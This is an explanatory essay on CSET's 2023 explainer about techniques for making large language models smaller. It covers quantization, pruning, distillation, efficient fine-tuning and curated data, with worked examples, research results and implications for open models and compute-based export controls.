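# "Techniques to Make Large Language Models Smaller": CSET's 2023 Explainer and Its Implications for AI Governance

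## What the explainer says and where it came from

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to write text from an enormous body of existing text. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, runs on one. The most capable models need expensive hardware both to build and to run, so engineers try to build smaller models with much of the same ability. This matters to governments because some of their AI rules work by limiting access to computing power, and those rules may not constrain a model that needs little of it.

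Kyle A. Miller and Andrew J. Lohn, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote *Techniques to Make Large Language Models Smaller* in 2023. It describes seven techniques in four pages, with two more of endnotes, and sketches some consequences for research, regulation and competition between states. It recommends no policy. The document doesn't give a month of publication, but it most likely came out that autumn, because its latest dated endnote cites software from September and CSET lists it among Lohn's publications between a report from August and one from December.

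Lohn has a doctorate in electrical engineering and worked on cybersecurity and AI at the RAND Corporation before CSET. In 2023 Lohn joined the White House National Security Council staff as Director for Emerging Technology, and by April 2026 was leading CSET's CyberAI Project, according to a biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC, 2026). Miller is an analyst on the same project. CSET's research areas include geopolitical competition and military uses of AI, which helps explain why its guide to making language models smaller ends with export controls.

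### The terms

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called parameters, or weights, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. During training, the developer's computers run through text, compare the model's guess at each next word with the real one, and adjust the parameters a little each time. Inference means running the finished model to get answers. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, usually to improve it at some task. All of this takes compute, which can mean either computing power or the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a job requires.

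Each parameter is stored in bits, the ones and zeros of computer memory. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI work. A model with 175 billion parameters takes up 350 gigabytes and needs several GPUs.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it and modify it. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the owner's service. The developer of an open-weight model may still keep the training data secret. *Open Foundation Models*, a post Miller wrote for CSET in March 2024, classifies a model as open based only on whether its weights are available.

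### Small and open

In 2023, the size of large language models seemed likely to protect the companies that already led the field. Miller and Lohn estimated that the models behind ChatGPT had 175 billion parameters or more and cost millions of dollars to train. Running them took dozens of high-end processors, and one press estimate put OpenAI's cost of serving its users at about $700,000 a day. Few universities could afford this. People in the industry spoke of a "moat" around the large technology companies, though Miller and Lohn cite a May 2023 article titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI".

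The explainer's central distinction is between small models, which are easy to use, and open models, which are easy to access. A model can be one without the other. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, was free to download in 2022 but awkward to run without a cluster of GPUs, and a company can offer a small model only through its own service. When a capable model is both small and open, people can run it on hardware its maker does not control, and all of Miller and Lohn's larger claims are about such models.

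They sort the seven techniques into two groups.

| Group | Technique | What it makes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Start small | Fewer parameters | Running and fine-tuning the model |
| Start small | Better data, and less of it | Training |
| Start small | A narrow domain or task | Storing and running the model, since it has less to know |
| Start small | Efficient fine-tuning | Adapting a finished model |
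| Get small | Quantization (fewer bits per parameter) | Memory, and the compute to run or train |
| Get small | Distillation (learning from a larger model's outputs) | Raising the ability of a small model |
| Get small | Pruning (removing unimportant parameters) | Memory and compute for running |

Miller and Lohn use "small" loosely to mean models that run well on one high-end GPU, typically those with fewer than 7 billion parameters but in some conditions as many as 70 billion. They concede in an endnote that training even a small model from scratch can still be costly. Most of the techniques they list save money for somebody who already has a model to work on.

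### The implications

From models that are both small and open, Miller and Lohn expect three effects:

- "Accelerating AI research and innovation", since more people can develop such models, and can do it faster and in more customized ways than with large proprietary ones.
- "Lowering the barrier to entry in certain areas of AI development", and with it "accelerating model proliferation" and "complicating governmental regulatory efforts". They add that this has "second-order implications" for safety and misuse.
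- "Allowing U.S. competitors to be fast followers" who can "leverage the open software for their own ends".

The explainer's last sentence adds that, as open models multiply, it will be "increasingly difficult to track how they are used", or to control their spread through measures such as "compute-based export controls". The Biden administration was tightening such controls at the time. CSET (2023) noted in its newsletter that the administration extended them in October 2023 to chips that Nvidia had designed for China to fall just below the previous year's limits.

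Miller and Lohn write that smaller models were "generally less capable than the largest", though many people chose them anyway because they were accessible and easy to customize. They describe the consequences less carefully. They say on the first page that small, open models "could have significant implications", but on the fourth that these models "are impacting" innovation, proliferation, regulation and international competition. In between, they explain techniques and give no evidence for the stronger wording.

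Miller's 2024 post for CSET supplies some of the missing reasoning. Limits on chips most affect those who train a model from scratch. A Chinese laboratory that downloads a finished American model skips that step, and fine-tuning needs far less compute. But Miller also notes that it was unclear how much the American releases helped, because developers in China, the United Arab Emirates and France were already releasing capable open models. Open models can also be tracked only partly, since public platforms such as Hugging Face, the main repository for these models, show who has released what but not private copies or private fine-tuning.

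### Do open weights speed up research?

CSET has since gathered evidence on the claim about research. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) chose eight families of open models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to Meta's Llama-3 (2024), mainly for their popularity and benchmark performance. They searched a database of more than 260 million scholarly articles for papers that named one of the families in the title or abstract, and reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers for each family. Of about 550 papers, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights. For comparison, they reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned closed models and found that 137 used one.

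They then sorted what the researchers had done with the open models into seven uses. Many papers fall under more than one.

| Use of an open model | Share of papers | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | In part |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% | In part |
| Compression | 27% | No |
| Other modification | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining (further broad training) | 8% | No |
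| Combining models | 8% | No |
| Testing on different hardware | 1% | No |

Research on closed models looked much narrower. All 129 papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3 relied on prompting, which means sending the model text and studying its replies. The other eight closed-model papers had fine-tuned an older OpenAI model through the company's service, and Miller and colleagues had to search for them separately. That service accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data, offered only a few settings and did not show users what changed inside the model. OpenAI had halved the data limit during the study.

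Compression techniques make up much of the explainer's "get small" group, and more than a quarter of the open-model papers used some form of compression. For example, Nvidia researchers used pruning and distillation to cut a Mistral model from 12 billion parameters to 8 billion, and released the result for others to build on. Pruning or quantizing a model requires access to its parameters. Distillation is a partial exception, because a student model can learn from a closed teacher model's outputs alone. Miller and colleagues count that version as prompting.

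Open weights clearly let researchers do things they otherwise could not, but a count of publications cannot establish whether research goes faster as a result. The count has no comparison with a world in which companies had kept these weights private, where some of the same people might have trained their own small models or worked on other problems. It also cannot show how much AI research needs weights, because the sample excluded papers that only prompted an open model, as well as work that companies and governments never publish. The best hint of acceleration is a single case from 2022, when university researchers used GPT-2 to demonstrate a way for models to handle long texts with less memory and compute. Others have cited their paper more than 2,000 times, and at least seven other papers in the sample used the method.

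The study also cannot separate the effects of openness from those of small size, because most of its models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and could run on one GPU or a few. Universities contributed to 87 percent of the open-model papers, and a university with a modest budget gains little from free weights that it cannot afford to run. This fits the explainer's pairing of openness and small size. The 87 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because academics publish more than anyone else and would dominate almost any sample of papers.

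### Lohn's forecasts about compute

The explainer falls between two longer CSET papers in which Lohn asked how long AI could advance by spending more on compute. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) started from OpenAI researchers' finding that the compute used for record-setting models had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, and calculated what continuing that trend would cost at cloud prices. They put the cost of training GPT-3, the largest OpenAI model of 2020, at a minimum of $1.65 million. A model on the trend line would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021 and more than the annual output of the United States economy by June 2026. Even if a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the cost would pass that threshold by May 2027.

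They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not already. Progress would then depend more on efficient algorithms and hardware, and on fitting models to particular applications. They did not expect efficiency to make up for the whole loss. Between 2012 and 2018, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match one landmark image-recognition system by a factor of 25, while the compute used for the largest models grew 300,000-fold.

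*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) examined how much extra spending improved performance. On one set of programming problems, OpenAI's published results implied that a $10 million model would succeed about 64 percent of the time and a $100 million model 74 percent. Extrapolating to a trillion dollars gave 91 percent. Yet developers had already reached 94.4 percent on the wider benchmark by finding more inventive ways to use GPT-4, which cost roughly $100 million to train.

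Large models also cost more to run, and Lohn derived how much more. Under a rule of thumb from Google's Chinchilla model about balancing size against data, the best number of parameters grows roughly with the square root of the training budget. The slow step in producing text is usually loading those parameters into the processor, which takes time in proportion to their number. Running costs therefore also follow the square root:

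cost of inference ≈ 2.35 × 10⁻⁵ × √(cost of training)

Inference on a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about 24 cents per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), and spending a hundred times more on training makes inference ten times more expensive. Lohn estimated that a company could cut the 24 cents to about 4 by building a smaller model than the rule suggests and storing each parameter in fewer bits. Both methods are in the explainer, and they appealed to the largest companies as much as to those shut out by the moat.

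Users also seemed to prefer smaller models. In July 2023, Hugging Face users downloaded the smallest of Meta's first LLaMA models, with 7 billion parameters, 25 times as often as the 65-billion-parameter version. This is suggestive at best, since anyone who needed top performance was probably paying for a closed model and would not appear in the figures. In its summary of the paper, CSET forecast that future progress may rely more on shrinking models and using existing ones inventively than on buying more compute.

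The narrow prediction came true. By late 2023 Lohn could show that compute for the largest models was growing more slowly than before, and no company has come near spending the equivalent of annual US GDP on one model. The broader forecast has done badly. Lohn thought companies appeared "more reluctant to increase their spending", but in January 2025 Microsoft said it expected to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in its 2025 fiscal year. That figure is a company-wide total rather than the cost of one training run, but it is hard to reconcile with reluctance to spend more.

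Companies may never have had to choose between shrinking models and spending more on them. Lohn suggested this when discussing distillation, saying that a company might train one large, expensive model and use it to train many cheap ones. Revenue from the small models would then cover the cost of the large one, unless a competitor first bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the large model's answers and trained a copy on them.

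## Shrinking a finished model: quantization and pruning

Anyone who holds the weights of a large model can shrink it by storing each weight less precisely (quantization) or by deleting some of the weights (pruning). Both techniques do little harm to the model's performance up to a point and a great deal beyond it. That point varies far more between models and methods than Miller and Lohn suggest in the short paragraph they give each technique.

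### Storing each weight in fewer bits

The simplest form of quantization rounds weights to an evenly spaced grid. The software takes a group of weights, finds the largest in absolute size, and computes the spacing of the grid, or scale. For b bits per weight the scale is

s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

It then divides each weight by s, rounds the result to a whole number and stores it in b bits. It stores s once for the whole group. To use a weight, it multiplies the stored number by s.

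For example, a model might contain the weights 0.70, −0.21, 0.06 and 0.33. At 4 bits the largest integer is 7, so the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1. Dividing the weights by the scale gives 7, −2.1, 0.6 and 3.3, which round to 7, −2, 1 and 3. Multiplying these by the scale gives 0.7, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. At 2 bits the largest integer is 1, so the scale is 0.7 and the same steps give 0.7, 0, 0 and 0, which loses most of the information.

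The one large weight causes the rounding error by widening the grid spacing for the others. Smaller groups limit this. If the same four weights form two pairs, each with its own scale, then 0.33 is the largest in its pair and is not rounded to zero even at 2 bits. At 4 bits, 0.06 comes back as about 0.05 instead of 0.1. The additional scales take up storage. A 16-bit scale for every 64 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight.

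For a model with 70 billion parameters, the memory before scales is:

| Bits per weight | Memory | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | Two 80 GB data-center GPUs |
| 4 | 35 GB | One 48 GB workstation GPU |
| 2 | 17.5 GB | One 24 GB gaming GPU |

These figures are minimums, because the model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Miller and Lohn list some 70-billion-parameter models as able to run on a single high-end GPU because quantization reduces the memory they need. At 16 bits, a model of that size would not fit.

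The explainer's example reduces a model from 64 bits per parameter to 16, but language models don't normally start at 64. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (Dade, Morri and colleagues, 2026) gives 32 bits as the standard format for neural networks, with 16, 8 and 4 as the common reductions. *A Survey on Model Compression for Large Language Models* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which Miller and Lohn cite, assumes 16 bits when calculating GPT-3's memory needs. The savings that matter to most users therefore come from going below 16 bits, which the explainer's example doesn't cover.

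Plain rounding treats each weight separately. By 2023 there was a better method, which Miller and Lohn also cite. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, judged the rounding by its effect on each layer's output. If W stands for the layer's weights and X for a sample of its inputs, the method searches for rounded weights Ŵ that make

‖WX − ŴX‖²

as small as possible. It rounds one column of weights at a time, and after each column it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to cancel the error. Suppose two weights always receive the same input. If rounding raises the first by 0.04, lowering the second by 0.04 leaves their combined output unchanged.

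Frantar and colleagues used GPTQ to quantize OPT-175B, an open model from Meta about the size of GPT-3, in about four hours on one GPU. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The 16-bit model scored 8.34. At 4 bits, plain rounding raised perplexity to 10.54, while GPTQ raised it to only 8.37. At 3 bits, plain rounding raised it to about 7,300, making the model useless, while GPTQ gave 8.68. At 2 bits, GPTQ gave 9.58 with groups of 128 weights and 8.94 with groups of 32.

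The 3-bit model took up 63 GB and ran on one 80 GB GPU instead of five. It also produced text 3.25 times as fast, because the processor had less to load. But the processor did no less arithmetic, since the software expands each weight again before using it, so Miller and Lohn's statement that fewer bits require less "compute to run or train" is too simple for this kind of quantization. The speedup is largest for somebody running a model alone on one machine. It shrinks when a company serves many users at once, because the processor then loads the weights once for all of them. Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues found in *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) that there was no speedup once a processor handled 256 requests together.

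### Is 2 bits the limit?

Miller and Lohn describe 2 bits as "the extreme lower bound", but the formula above already goes lower. At 2 bits it uses only the integers −1, 0 and 1, and a choice among three values carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Models with such weights are called ternary. The GPTQ paper reports a perplexity of 9.20 for a ternary OPT-175B, although that version needed a scale for every eight weights and so took more storage than the 2-bit ones.

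More convincing examples come from models trained to be ternary from the start. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Dade and colleagues, who work at a company that makes software for running such models, describe it as competitive with ordinary models of similar size. Ternary weights also remove the need for multiplication, because the processor only has to add, subtract or skip each input. Stored at 2 bits each, BitNet's weights would take about 500 MB, compared with 4 GB at 16 bits.

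BitNet was trained to use rounded weights rather than shrunk after training, and the difference matters for the explainer's claim. Quantizing a finished model takes hours and a small sample of text. In quantization-aware training, the developer keeps a high-precision copy of the weights, runs the model with rounded ones, and uses the resulting errors to correct the copy, so the model learns to work with coarse weights. This costs more than ordinary training, as Maskey and colleagues point out, and the savings come only when the model runs. Doing the training arithmetic at low precision can make training cheaper, but it is less stable.

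Three papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how far this can go. Zhang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models*, argues that 1.58 bits is the limit. Zhang proves that with more than 1 bit per weight, a large enough network can come as close as you like to any continuous function, a property called universal approximation, but that with exactly 1 bit, networks cannot approximate some functions. However, the 1-bit proof assumes that every weight is either 0 or 1, so a weight can pass on an input or drop it, but cannot subtract it. Practical 1-bit models use −1 and +1, or two values fitted to the weights, so the proof does not rule them out.

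Maskey and colleagues asked how best to use a fixed amount of memory, about 7.8 GB, and trained three models to fill it: 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, 12 billion at 4 bits and 31 billion at 1 bit. They fitted the quantized values to the actual distribution of the weights instead of spacing them evenly. Both low-bit models outperformed the 16-bit one on all twelve benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the 16-bit model scored 33.2 percent, the 4-bit model 50.9 percent and the 1-bit model 51.6 percent. They conclude that it is best to use the lowest precision that remains stable and as many parameters as then fit in memory.

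Most of that gain came from going down to 4 bits, though. The 1-bit model beat the 4-bit one on nine benchmarks, often narrowly, and lost on three, including a test of school mathematics. It also generated text more slowly, at 61 tokens per second compared with 79. The comparison matches the models on the memory they use when running, but not on training computation. On the same amount of text, a 31-billion-parameter model takes about eight times as much arithmetic to train as a 4-billion-parameter one.

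Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, raise a different concern, that the usual scores don't show how much information low-bit models lose. They trained small models on biographies they had invented, so they could calculate how many bits of information each model had stored. A ternary model with 25 million parameters stored 9 percent as much as an otherwise identical 16-bit model, and one with 50 million stored 6 percent. Yet the smaller ternary model's perplexity was 1.58 times as high as its 16-bit counterpart's, which looks like a modest penalty.

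That result is alarming but may not carry over to larger models. Maskey and colleagues' 31-billion-parameter model, 600 times the size of the largest one here, did well on MMLU, which depends heavily on stored facts. Paudel and Sheshappanavar also gave their models more facts than they could hold. With fewer facts, the 50-million-parameter ternary model kept 78 percent. Even the overloaded models first learned the facts and then lost them late in training, and a different schedule for the size of the training steps raised the amount stored by a factor of 2.7 at 25 million parameters and 4.3 at 50 million. The failure therefore came from training, not from a limit on what ternary weights can store. It still weakens any argument for low precision based only on loss or perplexity.

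The explainer's lower bound is therefore wrong for models trained at low precision, but it is close to right for finished models and may be too low. Zhu and colleagues list a method that compressed a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 2 bits but raised its perplexity by about 3 points, roughly nine times the increase GPTQ caused in OPT-175B at 3 bits. In the biography experiments, the methods that Paudel and Sheshappanavar applied after training preserved no measurable knowledge below 4 bits.

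### Removing weights

Pruning software scores each part of a model by importance and deletes the parts with the lowest scores. The developer may then retrain what remains. An endnote in the explainer mentions four types of pruning, each removing different parts of the network, but doesn't name them. Zhu and colleagues distinguish three types: unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network, structured pruning removes whole units such as neurons or layers, and semi-structured pruning removes individual weights in a regular pattern.

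Single weights are the easiest to remove without harm, but removing them saves the least. A deleted weight becomes a zero in a large grid of numbers, and an ordinary processor still multiplies by it. Storage shrinks only if the software keeps just the surviving weights and records their positions. One bit per position is enough for that record, so removing half the weights reduces a 16-bit model to 9 bits per original weight rather than 8, and a 4-bit model to 3 rather than 2.

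Some NVIDIA chips can skip zeros if two of every four neighboring weights are zero. To fit this pattern, the software has to delete some important weights. Removing a whole layer doesn't require the pattern, because it leaves an ordinary, smaller model that runs faster on any hardware. But it deletes the layer's important weights along with the unimportant ones.

The choice of score matters a great deal. The traditional one is the size of the weight, on the reasoning that small weights do little. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, showed why this goes wrong. What a weight adds to the output is its value times its input, and in large language models a few inputs are about 100 times bigger than the rest. Their method, Wanda, therefore multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input, which it measures on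 a small sample of text:

score = |weight| × size of input

Suppose one weight is 0.5 with an input of 0.1, and another is 0.1 with an input of 2. Pruning by size removes the second weight and changes the output by 0.2. Wanda scores them 0.05 and 0.2, so it removes the first and changes the output by only 0.05.

Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights from Meta's LLaMA models, without retraining, and averaged accuracy over seven tests. When they chose which weights to delete by size, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 60.0 to 46.9 percent and the 65-billion-parameter model from 67.0 to 62.7. With Wanda, accuracy fell less, to 54.2 and 66.7, but ordinary hardware could not speed up the resulting models. When they restricted Wanda to the two-in-four pattern that the chips can exploit, accuracy dropped to 48.5 and 62.8.

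Developers who want a smaller and faster model usually remove whole structures and then retrain. NVIDIA cut Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 36 layers to 24, which left about 6 billion parameters. It then trained the pruned model to imitate the original, a form of distillation, on about 90 billion tokens. This took eight hours on 768 H100 GPUs, or about 6,000 GPU hours. The pruned model ran 30 percent faster than the smaller Qwen3-4B and scored higher on MMLU (72.5 against 70.0). If renting a GPU costs $2.50 per hour, the retraining would cost about $15,000, which a university department could pay but a hobbyist probably would not.

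MMLU may make the result look better than it is, because picking an answer from a list is easier than writing out a chain of reasoning or a working program. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examines another NVIDIA model, a Llama with half its layers removed and then retrained on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, it kept only 49 percent of the original's score on school mathematics problems and 34 percent on a programming test. The paper treats this as suggestive evidence because the model differs in several ways from those in its controlled experiments.

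### How limited is the impact?

According to Miller and Lohn, pruning has "only a limited impact on performance" because it removes parameters of low importance. In the widest recent test of this claim, *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026), Cheng, Wu and colleagues pruned and quantized twelve public models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and later added two more. They measured, in nats per token, how much less probability each model gave to correct answers in mathematics, programming and question answering. A loss of 0.7 nats means the model gives each correct token about half its former probability, and a loss of 6 nats means about one four-hundredth.

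They pruned the smallest weights across the whole model. In a separate set of small models, which they used to study the pattern closely, losses rose steeply once less than 80 percent of the weights remained. The public models varied much more. The table shows the change in loss for four of them, where a negative number means the loss fell.

| Model | Mathematics, 70% of weights kept | Programming, 70% kept | Question answering, 70% kept | Mathematics, 4 bits | Mathematics, 3 bits |
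|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.79 | 0.13 | 10.73 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4.04 | 4.69 | 3.59 | 0.33 | 18.46 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.68 | 0.77 | 2.89 | 0.94 | 20.35 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.68 |

Removing 30 percent of the weights barely harmed OLMo-3-32B but ruined Gemma-3-27B. Size does not explain the difference, since the two models are similar in size and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model withstood pruning better than the 27-billion one. Cheng and colleagues did not establish what makes a model family robust to pruning. The damage also varied by task. Question answering suffered most in Gemma-4-31B and least in the Qwen3 models, where its loss even improved. That improvement may mean little, because four pruned versions of OLMo-3-32B also had a lower question-answering loss but did not produce a higher share of exactly correct answers.

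Quantization was safer at 8 and 6 bits, where no model changed by more than 0.01 nats. At 4 bits, most of the larger models lost a few tenths of a nat, and some of the smaller ones lost one or two. At 3 bits, twelve of the fourteen models collapsed, with losses of roughly 6 to 28 nats. The two that did not collapse were both OLMo-3 models.

These figures overstate the harm a careful user would do. Cheng and colleagues used plain rounding, mostly with one scale for a whole row of weights, and GPTQ had already shown in 2022 that a 3-bit model could still work with better rounding. Pruning weights by size is also crude. When the team switched to Wanda and kept half the weights, the mathematics loss of Gemma-3-4B fell from 7.00 nats to 0.48 and that of Qwen3-4B from 1.31 to 0.19. The two methods did not prune exactly the same parts of the model, but the improvement is too large for that to be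 the main reason.

"Limited impact" therefore describes light pruning fairly, as well as heavier pruning when the method is good and the model happens to be robust, but it is wrong as a general statement. The explainer also assumes that software can identify unimportant parameters, and the gap between Wanda and scoring by size shows that a reasonable scoring method can get this badly wrong. The phrase fits 4-bit quantization better than pruning. Quantizing to 4 bits cuts memory by three quarters, and in these tests it usually did less harm than removing 30 percent of the weights from a Gemma model.

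### What both methods need

Neither technique creates ability, and pruning followed by retraining shows this most clearly. *Small LLMs* (2026) compares two 4-billion-parameter models, one made by pruning Meta's Llama-3.1-8B by half and retraining it, the other trained from scratch. With 10 billion tokens of training each, the pruned model averaged 66.3 percent on eight tests and the one trained from scratch averaged 46.8. With 30 billion tokens, the scores were 68.6 and 55.5. The pruned model's lead came from the training Meta had already done, and it narrowed with more training.

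Companies use the same method on their own models. Mistral, a French developer, made its Ministral 3 models by repeatedly pruning and distilling the larger Mistral Small 3.1. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes this as requiring far less compute than training each small model from scratch.

Somebody must therefore have trained the large model first, and anyone who wants to shrink it must have its weights. According to ISTA's *New algorithms cut size of GPT-scale models* (2023), an announcement from the Austrian institute of the group behind GPTQ, the group's pruning method SparseGPT came about because several large language models became public in the summer of 2022, when Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh were eager to try out their ideas on pruning. They could not have tried them on the model behind ChatGPT, because OpenAI did not release its weights.

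## Training a small model: better data, cheap fine-tuning and distillation

A developer who can't get a large model's weights can still train a small model, and can use the large model's answers as training data. Miller and Lohn list better data, cheap fine-tuning and distillation as separate techniques. Developers often combine them, and the explainer's example of better data is partly distillation.

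### Better data

Miller and Lohn advise developers to use "less, but better, data", and cite phi-1, a model that Microsoft researchers built to write short Python programs. In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues argued that most code on the web is poor material for learning to program, because much of it sets configuration options or makes no sense outside its original project. They trained phi-1, which has 1.3 billion parameters, on about 7 billion tokens in four days on eight GPUs. Phi-1 solved 50.6 percent of the problems on HumanEval, a test of writing Python functions. StarCoder, a model 12 times as large and trained on a trillion tokens, solved 33.6 percent.

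OpenAI's closed models did much of the work on the data:

- About 6 billion tokens were code from the web. GPT-4 rated the educational value of some 100,000 samples, and the team trained a simple classifier on those ratings to filter the rest.
- Just under 1 billion tokens were Python textbooks written by GPT-3.5.
- About 180 million tokens were exercises with solutions, also written by GPT-3.5.

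So another model wrote about a sixth of phi-1's data and helped select the rest. The teacher mattered more than that fraction suggests, because fine-tuning on the exercises alone raised phi-1's score from 29 percent to 50.6 percent, slightly above the 47 percent of GPT-3.5 itself. Its successor, phi-1.5, relied far more on synthetic text. Only 6 billion of its roughly 27 billion training tokens came from people, according to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023).

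Filtering alone helped. A smaller model with 350 million parameters stalled at 12.2 percent on unfiltered code but reached 17.7 percent on filtered code, with less training. Adding the textbooks raised this to 20.1 percent. But the explainer's claim that better data allows a lower compute budget "without sacrificing performance" needs qualifying. The budget for phi-1 excludes whatever OpenAI spent on training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Phi-1 also matched bigger models only at short Python tasks, so it illustrates the explainer's advice to build for a narrow domain as much as its advice about data.

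### Cheap fine-tuning

Fine-tuning every weight in a model takes several times as much memory as running it, because the training software keeps extra running figures for each weight that it changes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, avoided most of this by freezing all the original weights and training a small addition to them. For a grid of weights W, the adapted version is

W′ = W + BA

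Suppose W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, with 16.8 million weights. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, together they contain 65,536 weights, about 0.4 percent as many. Their product, BA, is the same size as W, so adding it can change every weight in W, but only in patterns that can be built from eight columns and eight rows (a "rank" of 8). Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task seldom needs anything more complicated. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins. After training, the developer can permanently add BA to W, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

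On GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000 and did as well as full fine-tuning or better. Memory use fell only from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, since the frozen weights still have to be loaded. An endnote in the explainer cites QLoRA, a variant that reduces memory use further by quantizing the frozen model. At 4 bits, GPT-3's weights would take about 88 gigabytes. LoRA saves the most on storage. Each adaptation of GPT-3 takes 35 megabytes, so a hundred specialized versions need about 354 gigabytes, including the shared base model, instead of 35 terabytes.

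LoRA leaves all the original weights unchanged and adds new ones, whereas Miller and Lohn describe the technique as "updating the most important parts of a model" and freezing the rest. They are still right that adapting a capable model is cheap once somebody has released it.

### How distillation works

The original distillation method came from image and speech recognition. An image classifier assigns a probability to every possible label. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) pointed out that the probabilities of the wrong labels are informative. Given a picture of a BMW, a good classifier assigns a very low probability to "garbage truck" but a far lower one to "carrot". A student model trained only on the correct label, "BMW", doesn't receive this information.

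The probabilities of wrong labels are often too close to zero to affect the student's training, so Hinton and colleagues raised them with a setting called temperature, T. If the teacher's scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of label i is

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If the teacher gives the correct label a score of 4 and two wrong labels scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at a temperature of 1, and about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 2. The higher temperature makes the order of the two wrong labels easier to learn. The student calculates its own probabilities at the same temperature as the teacher, and training adjusts the student's weights until the two sets of probabilities match. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

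In a test on handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training and 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like only from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for other digits.

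A language model also calculates a set of probabilities for each token it writes, but the owner of a closed model doesn't have to reveal them. Developers now commonly distill models without them. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, CSET's interim executive director, Helen Toner (2026), described distillation in this newer sense as a way of producing training data. The developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, throws out bad answers, and fine-tunes the student to predict the teacher's text token by token. At each step the student learns from one token instead of a set of probabilities, which gives it less information. But a long worked solution shows it how the teacher reached the answer, and anyone who can pay for the teacher's service can collect such solutions.

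### How much transfers

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek directly compared two ways of training a smaller model to reason. R1 is an open-weight model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open models, including a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, on 800,000 samples generated with R1. It separately trained the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. In this method, the model attempts problems many times, and training reinforces the attempts that reach the right answer.

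| Test (percent correct) | Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning alone | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 72.6 | 47.0 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.3 | 91.6 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.1 | 55.0 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2 | 40.2 | 65.9 |

Distillation produced the best scores on all four tests and brought the student within 10 points of its teacher, R1. The student is also much easier to host, because R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 21 times as many. The reduction in computation is less than 21-fold, since R1 uses only 37 billion parameters per token.

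The comparison does not include the cost of training R1, which had to exist before it could be distilled into smaller models. DeepSeek also wrote that progress beyond the current frontier may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

The amount of distinct training data matters too. In the distillation part of their compression study, Cheng and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune three small Gemma models on a teacher model's answers. Each model trained on about 200,000 tokens in total, but the researchers varied how much of that was repetition. When the models went over the same small set of answers about twelve times, all three became worse at question answering than before fine-tuning, with loss rising by 0.29 nats for the smallest model, 2.55 for the middle one and 4.85 for the largest. With nine times as much distinct data and the same total amount of training, every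 model improved by about one nat.

These datasets are tiny next to DeepSeek's, and the damage depended partly on the training settings. Halving the size of the training steps cut the harm to mathematics and programming roughly tenfold. Still, the result suggests that a developer can't train indefinitely on a teacher model's answers to a few questions. Distilling a broad set of abilities probably takes many questions, which is one reason the owner of a closed model may notice the distillation.

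### Do students keep their teachers' generality?

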